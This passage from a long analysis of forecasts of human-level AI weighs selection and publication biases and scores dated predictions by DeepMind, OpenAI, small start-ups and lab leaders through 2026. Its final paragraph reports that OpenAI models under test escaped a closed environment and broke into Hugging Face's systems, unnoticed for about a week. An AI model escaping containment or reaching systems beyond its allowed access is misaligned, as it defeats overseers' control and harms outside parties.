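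A selection effect can be large even if nobody is biased. Suppose that many people estimate the date of human-level AI honestly, and that their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose also that only the 5% with the earliest dates become AGI researchers. To join them, a person's date must be at least 1.645 standard deviations early, or before about the middle of 2033. Most of the group will be earlier than that. The group's average distance from the mean is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, divided by the share of people beyond it:

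0.1031 / 0.05 = 2.06 standard deviations, or 20.6 years.

The new AGI researchers therefore expect human-level AI in 2029, on average. If the true date is 2050, the population as a whole is exactly right, but anyone who asks only the AGI researchers gets an answer about 21 years too early.

Real selection is less strict, since people choose a field for many reasons. But if the half of the population with the earlier predictions entered the field, their average would still be eight years early, at 2042. The effect grows in proportion to the disagreement. With a standard deviation of 20 years, their average would be 16 years early, and real predictions differ by a century or so.

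AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, which is therefore at most about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. Selection can't account for more than the whole gap because the other likely causes, such as specialists underestimating how long their own projects will take, also make their dates earlier. This limit would fail if specialists had learned things that made their dates later, because selection would then have to offset that knowledge as well as produce the gap.

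If AGI researchers know more, we should give their dates extra weight, whereas selection is a reason to discount them. Grace considered whether the spread of their answers could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers were underestimating how long their own projects would take, their waiting times might all be shorter than other AI researchers' by the same fraction. Selection would make their answers look like the earliest of the other AI researchers' answers. Better knowledge might narrow the range of dates or rule some out. She found that all three explanations roughly fit the data.

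Following the same people over time would be a better test. If selection explains the gap, AGI researchers already predicted early dates before they entered the field, whereas if knowledge explains it, their dates moved earlier as they learned more. Short-range forecasts of intermediate milestones could also help, because people who know more should forecast them more accurately, even when progress is slow, while people selected for optimism should predict most of them too early. The collection allows neither test because it consists mostly of single statements about one distant event.

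AI Impacts' later surveys showed that AI researchers in general have since moved toward the specialists' dates. This could mean that the specialists knew something that took years to spread, or equally that new systems surprised researchers who had never been especially optimistic. In the second case, the specialists may have been right to expect rapid progress without having better reasons for it.

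### Who announces a date

Publication is another filter, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably find the earlier date more interesting. People also tend to say what they think others don't already believe.

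Sceptics often give no date, so their predictions can't be entered in a table of years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

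AI Impacts describes ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it because it will be part of the world they are describing, and the other five have no reason to. A reader who collects predictions from these books will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

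To estimate how much the tendency to publish early dates affects public predictions, AI Impacts compared surveys with the public statements of similar people. The AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, for example, against 2051 for AI researchers in the collection. People surveyed at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence said 2040, against 2033 for AGI researchers in the collection. In about half the comparisons the survey date was later, and in the rest the dates differed little. AI Impacts concluded that the tendency makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. This estimate is very rough, partly because Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison.

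The filter may also help explain why the public predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 18 years apart, while those of similar groups were only ten years apart in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The tendency of public predictions to be bolder than the field as a whole may have been stronger in the early decades. All six public predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than thirty years away. Yet in Michie's 1973 poll, 42% of the computer scientists expected it to take more than fifty years, and only 27% expected it within twenty. Six predictions are too few for a firm comparison.

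Short-range predictions seem to be subject to the same selection effect. Of eleven predictions about 2025 that the blogger jessicata checked, eight overestimated what AI would do. Jessicata suggests that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable near-term predictions. Todd scored AI experts' predictions over a partly overlapping period and found that they had underestimated AI.

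## Dates and claims announced by small groups

There is no complete list of the small groups that have tried to build human-level AI, or of the dates they gave. A start-up's website usually disappears when the company closes, so groups that failed without publicity are the most likely to be missing. We can find patterns in the known cases, but we can't use them to estimate what share of small groups forecast well.

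Many statements also name no year, so nobody can score them for accuracy. In December 2012, for example, Ben Goertzel said his team hoped to turn OpenCog, its open-source AI project, which was then controlling characters in video games, "eventually" into AI at or above the human level. Early dated forecasts are easiest to find for DeepMind and OpenAI, because both companies became famous enough for people to look up what their founders had expected.

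### Shane Legg's estimate

Shane Legg was a researcher at University College London in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. In a blog post that year, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. After working out his beliefs in more detail, he still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

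Legg later described this forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of late dates. In such a curve, the cube of the median waiting time equals the most likely waiting time multiplied by the square of the average. Counting from 2009, the most likely wait was 16 years and the average was 19, so the median was

(16 × 19²)^(1/3) = 5,776^(1/3) ≈ 17.9 years.

Legg therefore put even odds on human-level AI by about 2027. The year he thought most likely has passed, but his forecast isn't overdue yet, even under the strictest definition of the term.

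Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future of AI, objected in the comments that Legg was too confident, because people with similar knowledge disagreed with him. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and general AI gave similar dates, though he admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he had asked. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, he told Kruel that he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The middle of his forecast had hardly moved, but he now gave more weight to later dates. In 2009 he had given a 10% chance to all the years outside 2018 to 2036, and now he gave 10% to the years after 2050 alone.

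Legg has kept to roughly the same date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people do, while full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. If "roughly human level" meant minimal AGI, he has held his date for a quarter of a century, which is very unusual, but if it meant full AGI, his date has slipped to the early 2030s.

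The dates Legg gave for two of his intermediate forecasts have passed, and both dates were somewhat too early. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The American machine Frontier did so in 2022, a delay ratio of about 1.2. At the end of 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. The closest match is probably Gato, a single network that DeepMind published in 2022 and that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Gato couldn't process sound, so the delay ratio is at least 1.3.

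### What OpenAI's founders expected

In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks. It estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs. These figures come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), a collection of emails that OpenAI released while Musk, a co-founder and early funder, was suing it.

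In one of the emails, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas" for AGI but that researchers would find them with enough computing power. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would be large enough for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. By this estimate, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025.

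Sutskever's emails that summer included several other dated forecasts, which allow a rough score.

| Forecast, mid-2017 | Time allowed | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | 1 month | Beat the world's best players two months later | 2 |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates balls | 6 months | OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019 | 4.7 |
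| "Completely solve" adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network) | 7 weeks | Still unsolved | At least 68 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | 3 years | Still unsolved | At least 3.1 |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | 3 years | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.8 |
| A real chance of AGI | 6 to 8 years | Not yet, under the stricter definitions | At least 1.2 |

Sutskever also expected that within three years AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics and consistently win programming competitions. AI had done neither by July 2020 but has since done both. The forecast in the last row of the table counts least against him, because "an actual chance" is weaker than even odds and "as little as four years" is an earliest date.

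He based his date for AGI on the assumption that hardware would become ten times faster each year for four or five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. But Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 was only about ten times as fast as its 2017 one, and laboratories made up part of the difference by buying far more chips.

Sutskever was also wrong about how AGI would be developed. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm by letting programs compete with one another in simulations, as OpenAI's Dota-playing programs did. The models that later made OpenAI famous learned mainly by predicting text. In 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". By December 2018 another co-founder, Sam Altman, was hoping to generate short stories within a year. Two months later the company published GPT-2, which could write them. The founders' forecasts for robots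 were much too early, and they were wrong about how AGI would come, but they still built some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

In December 2018, Elon Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change dramatically, so we can't tell whether his forecast was wrong.

DeepMind and OpenAI were small when their founders made these forecasts, so leaving them out would make small groups look worse than they were. But including them biases the record in favor of small groups, because early documents are more likely to survive from groups that succeeded. OpenAI's emails became public because its founders were fighting over a valuable company, while the emails of start-ups that closed mostly stayed private.

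### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

Some small groups announce an achievement instead of a date. In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company that two former Google researchers had founded in 2021, issued a press release headed *Integral AI Unveils World's First AGI-capable Model*. It gave three criteria for AGI:

- The system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar fields, without existing datasets or human intervention.
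- It learns them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
- Learning a skill takes no more energy than a person would need to learn it.

These criteria concern how a system learns and set no minimum for how much it can do. A robot that taught itself to fold towels safely and efficiently would satisfy all three for that skill, yet be unable to do office work. So a system could meet Integral AI's standard while falling far short of HLMI or LEAP's definition of AGI.

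The energy criterion is at least easy to measure. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so a person who practises a skill for 100 hours uses about 10 kilowatt-hours. A robot whose computer draws one kilowatt would have to learn the same skill within ten hours to use no more energy. The comparison also depends on whether we count the robot's earlier training and the person's childhood, but Integral AI could have chosen a rule for what to count, measured a few skills and published the results. Its release contains no energy figures, no list of the skills learned and no scores on any standard test. The company says that robots acquired new skills in real-world environments without supervision, and that it created an interactive sandbox to showcase the model. A demonstration chosen by a system's maker can show that the system does something, but not how often it fails or what else it can do.

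"AGI-capable" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. In the release, Jad Tarifi, the company's chief executive, described the model as "still in its infancy" and said the next task was to scale it up. *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (Danaylov, 2025) called the announcement a credible claim that AGI, "or at least the foundation of it", may have arrived. Danaylov was a sympathetic interviewer, and his article, last revised in July 2026, mentions no test by anyone outside the company. A year before the announcement, Tarifi had told him that "We Now Have All the Ingredients for AGI". Danaylov used the line in the title of *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI* (Socrates, 2024), which he published under a pen name.

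Without measurements, outsiders have no more reason to believe Integral AI's claim than the same claim from any other start-up, though the company may have a good idea about how machines should learn. It also gave no date by which the model would do a person's job, so readers can't check the announcement against a deadline.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a small Singapore-based company founded by Guan Wang and William Chen, published enough detail for others to check its work. In June 2025, its paper *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) presented a system with 27 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), compared with billions in large language models.

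They tested it on hard Sudokus, on mazes and on ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that illustrate a hidden rule, which the system must apply to a new grid. The model scored 41% on these puzzles, better than several well-known language models, and news of the result spread quickly.

The model drafts an answer, then repeatedly feeds the draft back into itself to improve it until it stops. In each round, two small networks take turns, a slow one that is supposed to plan and a fast one that is supposed to fill in details. Wang and colleagues based this pairing on the different speeds at which parts of the brain work and presented it as the main advance.

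ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that had never been public. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that the model scored 32% on these puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. The drop from 41% to 32% was at the high end of normal variation. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if the model had merely been tuned to the public puzzles, so the result was real, and impressive for such a small system.

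The team then changed one part at a time to find out what produced the score:

- Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the standard design behind language models, lowered the score by only about five percentage points, with no effort to tune the replacement.
- Allowing one round of correction instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
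- Training only on the 400 puzzles used for the evaluation, and dropping the other 560, reduced the score from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance came from learning those particular puzzles.

The third finding matters most for any claim about general intelligence. When the model answers, it receives only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, not the example grids, so it must have learned in training which rule belongs to which code. The correct answers stay hidden throughout, so this isn't cheating. But the model can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training, so new puzzles require new training. Training and testing together took more than nine hours for 100 puzzles. A language model that scores lower on the same test can attempt a new puzzle immediately, and can also do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

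Four months after Sapient's paper, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, published a simpler and better version of Sapient's model. *Less is More* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model uses a single two-layer network and keeps its current answer and a set of working notes in memory. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process.

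Jolicoeur-Martineau also explained why Sapient's model had been weaker. To save memory, Wang and colleagues had adjusted their network using only the last two steps of each six-step chain. They justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies when the steps have settled on a stable result, but Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that they probably hadn't. On a set of very hard Sudokus, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4%, against 55.0% for Sapient's. Putting the shortcut back reduced the Tiny Recursive Model's score to 56.5%, and splitting the model into two networks, as the brain analogy suggested, reduced it to 82.4%.

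The Tiny Recursive Model won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards in 2025. Others have since made smaller versions, including one with 2 million parameters described in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) noted that part of the model's scores could come from extra computation during the test, or from assumptions specific to these puzzles, rather than from the design itself.

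Sapient found something useful, but its explanation of why it worked was mostly wrong. Because Sapient published its code, others discovered this within months, and a researcher at a much larger company could overtake Sapient. Integral AI avoided that risk by releasing so little.

The paper was more restrained than its publicity. Wang and colleagues wrote that although some people think mastering ARC-AGI would signal true AGI, the benchmark's main purpose is to expose obstacles to progress. *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that by November 2025 the founders were confident their model would be the first to reach AGI. "It's not guessing," Chen told Roytburg. "It's thinking." He argued that AGI would come from smaller, more efficient designs rather than bigger transformers.

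Progress on the benchmark since then hasn't supported him. A large laboratory's general-purpose model has now mastered a harder test than the one Sapient became known for. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that frontier models were scoring about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before OpenAI's Astra reached 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Astra scored the 99.9% mentioned earlier with OpenAI's own software, which improved the model's memory.

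### Does a missing idea mean a later date?

A founder who thinks that current methods lack something essential might be expected to give a later date than the head of a large laboratory, who mostly needs to keep improving those methods. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, is the best-known example. He has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level AI. While he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*.

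| Forecaster | What was missing | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | The right algorithms | 2025 to 2028 | 16 to 19 |
| Sutskever at OpenAI, 2017 | "Several key ideas", which more computing would reveal | 2023 to 2025, at the earliest | 6 to 8 |
| LeCun, while at Meta | An alternative to language models | "Several years if not a decade", or longer | Up to 10, or more |
| Chen at Sapient, 2025 | A new design, which Sapient had begun | "In the next decade" | Up to 10 |
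| Tarifi at Integral AI, 2025 | A new design, which Integral AI had | Already "AGI-capable" | 0 |

The heads of the leading laboratories were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 when the Forecasting Research Institute summarised their views in 2025. LeCun and Chen allowed more time, and Tarifi allowed none. These differences seem to depend less on whether forecasters think an idea is missing than on whether they think they have found it, because those who think they have it need to allow time only for engineering, not for a discovery. Sutskever thought the ideas would come quickly once computers were fast enough.

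The dates cast doubt on the assumption that the smallest groups always make the boldest forecasts. Chen's company was tiny, and he gave himself more time than the head of almost any large laboratory did. But five people, speaking about different things over a span of sixteen years, are too few to establish a pattern.

Small groups have sometimes forecast much earlier dates than the field as a whole. In 2022 Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the start-up Conjecture, roughly estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. AI researchers surveyed that summer gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. Since then, researchers' forecasts have moved much closer to his date, and the large laboratories now forecast earlier dates than he did. His estimate can't be scored until 2030, and a single forecast is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

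### Money and belief

Small groups need money, and an early date can help them raise it. In January 2018 Greg Brockman wrote to Musk about OpenAI's fundraising. He said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that those people were willing to donate and very willing to invest. Sapient was also planning to raise money when Chen gave his interview.

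Investors don't have to believe the date for this to work. By March 2018, Altman was considering an arrangement in which large companies could earn up to 50 times their investment if OpenAI built some form of profitable AGI. An investor who would earn 50 times the stake on success and lose everything on failure breaks even at a success probability of

1 / 50 = 2%,

ignoring the years spent waiting. A founder therefore only has to persuade investors that AGI *can* happen within ten years, which is all Brockman said. If it doesn't, most investors have lost a bet that they already knew was unlikely to pay off. The missed dates in Sutskever's emails did no visible harm to OpenAI. Musk's complaint in 2018 was that the company had too little money to compete with Google, and he didn't mention the unsolved robotics.

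Predicting an early date for human-level AI hasn't always helped a researcher's career. In 2009 Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". At that time, a researcher who forecast human-level AI by 2025 was risking their reputation for very little money, which suggests that Legg, at least, believed his forecast.

OpenAI's founders also seem to have believed what they said. The ten-year pitch to donors was no bolder than what Sutskever had told Musk in an email six months earlier, although Musk was also a funder and the email asked for more GPUs. Their negotiations over control of the company are better evidence. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying.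 They took a serious risk over control of something that didn't exist, which makes little sense if AGI was only a story for investors. But they may also have wanted more control for themselves. OpenAI also published these emails to defend itself against Musk, so it had good reason to choose flattering ones.

A founder's forecast can be sincere and still be wrong, and founders are unusually convinced that AGI is near, even compared with their own employees. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years, or by about 2035. Sutskever and Brockman both gave earlier dates, but they were describing what could happen, while the employees were estimating what was likely. The selection effect applies to founders too, since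 someone who expected AGI in fifty years would be unlikely to have founded OpenAI in 2015.

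## Dates announced by the leaders of large laboratories

By late 2026, the heads of most of the largest laboratories expected human-level AI before 2030, and OpenAI's president thought it might already exist. Some of them, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had been discussing AGI since OpenAI was a small group. They now run organisations that train frontier models, so they see more of the evidence than they did then, and far more money depends on what they say.

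### The dates in late 2026

Leaders usually say how many years away they expect AGI to be. The table converts these forecasts into calendar dates, which makes it easier to see whether a predicted date has changed.

| Laboratory | What its leaders forecast | Latest date | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Possibly already here (Brockman, September 2026) | By January 2029 (Altman, January 2025) |
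| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (Amodei, June 2026) | Early 2027 to early 2028 (Amodei, January 2025); late 2026 or early 2027 (the company, March 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 (Hassabis, October 2026) | 2028 to 2030 (Hassabis, early 2025) |
| xAI | AI that beats people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" (Musk, September 2026) | End of 2025 (Musk, April 2024); end of 2026 (Musk, 2025) |
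| Meta | AI that writes most of the code for Meta's own AI projects | April to October 2026 (Zuckerberg, April 2025) | None |

Altman's dates are the least precise. In January 2025 he said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. That month Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, was possible "in a few thousand days". If that means two to five thousand days, it covers dates from about 2030 to 2038. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported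 that Altman had said five months earlier that the singularity had arrived.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, such a system must match the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, use any digital interface, and reason through tasks that take hours, days or even weeks. A reader of jessicata's collection pointed out that this definition is weaker than it sounds, because a Nobel-level discovery takes years. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer".

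Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In May 2023 he said it could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In early 2025 he said three to five years. He gave the same answer in June 2026, give or take a year (澎湃新闻 [The Paper, a Shanghai news site], 2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*). By October he was saying two to three years, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

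The calendar dates have moved less than this suggests. His 2025 answer meant 2028 to 2030, his June 2026 answer meant 2029 to 2031, and his October answer meant late 2028 to late 2029, roughly the dates he gave almost two years before. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, adds that some outlets reported longer ranges from him in early 2026, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

Musk's dates have moved the most. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything in about 2030 to 2040, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In August 2026 he said that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.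 *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) argued that this was the 2024 prediction with a later date. Musk's longer-range forecast has moved too. In April 2024 he expected AI to exceed all humans combined in five years. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported a similar five-year forecast in July 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg's clearest dated forecast is about programming rather than AGI. In April 2025 he guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months.

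The forecasters can be compared by how many months their dates slip for each month that passes. This rate is 1 for a forecaster who always says "two years" and 0 for one who keeps to a fixed year. Between April 2024 and August 2026, about 29 months, Musk's date slipped by 24 months, a rate of 0.8. The middle of Hassabis's range slipped by about three months in 21, a rate of 0.1. The middle of Amodei's own range slipped by five months in 17, a rate of 0.3, but measured from the date that Anthropic gave in March 2025, the slip is eleven months in 15, a rate of 0.7.

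A forecaster can reasonably push back a predicted date without learning anything new. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given month, however long people have already waited, should always say it is the same number of years away, but couldn't honestly say it will arrive "next year for sure".

### Predictions that can be graded

Leaders have also made short-term predictions, mostly about what AI would do in their own industry. The table lists those whose deadline has passed or whose outcome is known.

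| Statement | Date made | Deadline | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed, and still not true on a strict reading | At least 1.6 |
| Altman: the first AI agents "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade | – |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed; date of fulfilment not established | Above 1 |
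| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI projects | April 2025 | October 2026 | Probably met | Probably below 1 |
| Altman: an "intern-level" AI research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Probably met, but with no agreed test | About 1 |
| OpenAI: AI makes "very small discoveries" | Late 2025 | End of 2026 | Met | Below 1 |
| OpenAI: AI makes "more significant discoveries" | Late 2025 | 2028 | Met early | About 0.5 or less |

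Musk's 2024 prediction is the clearest miss. jessicata graded it "mostly false" because AI at the end of 2025 was better than any person at some things and worse than most people at others. That is still true a year later. Musk's 2025 forecast of AI smarter than any human at anything has a deadline of the end of 2026, so it isn't in the table yet.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about what that meant. Counting every machine-generated line would make the claim almost meaningless, because a simple script can generate millions of useless lines. It is more sensible to count the code that large technology companies adopt, and jessicata expected AI's share of that to have been below 90% at the deadline. One reader linked to an analysis that found the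 claim false even at Anthropic. Another doubted that Anthropic was the most favourable test, since AI might write a larger share at companies that do routine programming.

It is unclear when the prediction came true, if it has. In June 2026, fifteen months after making it, Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which could mean 55% or 95%. If the share had reached 90% by then, the delay ratio for those companies is at most 15 / 6 = 2.5; otherwise it is higher. There is no established date for programming in general.

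The same sentence from Amodei is the main evidence for grading Zuckerberg's prediction as met. It came fourteen months after the prediction, within the 12 to 18 months Zuckerberg allowed, but Amodei gave no separate figure for Meta.

Altman's prediction about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can't be graded because "join the workforce" has no settled meaning. The prediction was true in 2025 if the phrase means that some companies used agents for some work, but false if it means that an agent held a job as an employee does. Altman also said only that 2025 *may* be the year. A commentator in jessicata's collection made a far less plausible prediction, that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months of further improvement. That prediction was specific enough to grade, and it was false.

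A reading of Altman's prediction between the two extremes is that an agent joins the workforce when it can do routine office jobs from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra plausibly meets this standard. It formatted a legal contract while booking a tennis court and searching for food in a company demonstration, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI released it twenty months after Altman's prediction, which would give a delay ratio of about 1.7.

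In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was on course to build a research assistant as capable as an intern by September 2026, and to automate the whole job of an AI researcher by 2028. He did not specify a test for the intern-level goal. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A laboratory might give either task to an able intern, so it seems fair to call the first goal "probably met". But an intern also learns on the job and can be left to work on a loosely described project for a summer, and a stricter test could have included those abilities.

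OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries were too cautious. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", but AI has already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Including the 2028 forecast makes the leaders look slightly better than they should, because a forecast for 2028 can be settled now only if the event comes early.

Many of the leaders' most widely reported statements can't go in the table. In September 2026 Amodei expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. This can't be scored, because people differ in what scares them and some were already scared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted Altman as expecting, by 2030, "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". This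 was already true when he said it, because DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structure of a protein in seconds, which no biologist can do.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Around the start of September 2026, Altman described AGI on the podcast *Sources* as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that announcing it would have no significance. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide.

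Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, agreed that AGI had arrived. Researchers outside the companies objected. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He added that ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Brockman had emphasised, measures how efficiently a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who had earlier criticised OpenAI's definitions, argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself establish a new category of intelligence.

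Walsh's objection concerns the machine and could turn out to be wrong. If people searched hard for such tasks and found none, he would have to concede. Johnson's objection would still stand, because no evidence could confirm the claim without a stable definition.

A loose definition also lets a speaker decide afterwards whether a forecast came true. In January 2025 Altman forecast that AGI would arrive within 48 months, by the end of the presidential term. If Astra counts as AGI, it took 20 months, a delay ratio of 0.4, and his forecast was too cautious. Under LEAP's definition Astra does not count, so his forecast is still open and may fail.

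OpenAI has lowered its expectations of AGI as it has brought the date closer. In 2023 it said AGI could "elevate humanity". By December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. In 2026 he told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* adds that he thought literal AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs.

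Hassabis has less room to redefine his target. In what he calls the Einstein Test, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He was already using a version of this benchmark in early 2025, so his definition hasn't become easier as his date approaches. Outsiders could in principle run the test. But it is very demanding, since almost no human would pass it, and a system that could do every office job might fail.

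In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose made a prediction that avoids the problem: one or more companies would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created AGI. Brockman's statement more or less fulfilled it. Roose also expected the claims to reflect a real change in what AI could do, but that part of his prediction is much harder to score.

### Do the leaders know more?

Leaders might give earlier dates than other people because they have better information. They use models months before anyone else can, and they know how much of their company's code AI writes and whether it speeds up their research. OpenAI, for example, slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing, so its staff knew what the model could do before it came out. In early December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman described the company's next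 class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, a claim the public had no way to check.

A laboratory with access to a model doesn't necessarily understand it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody on OpenAI's team reportedly noticed for about a week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.

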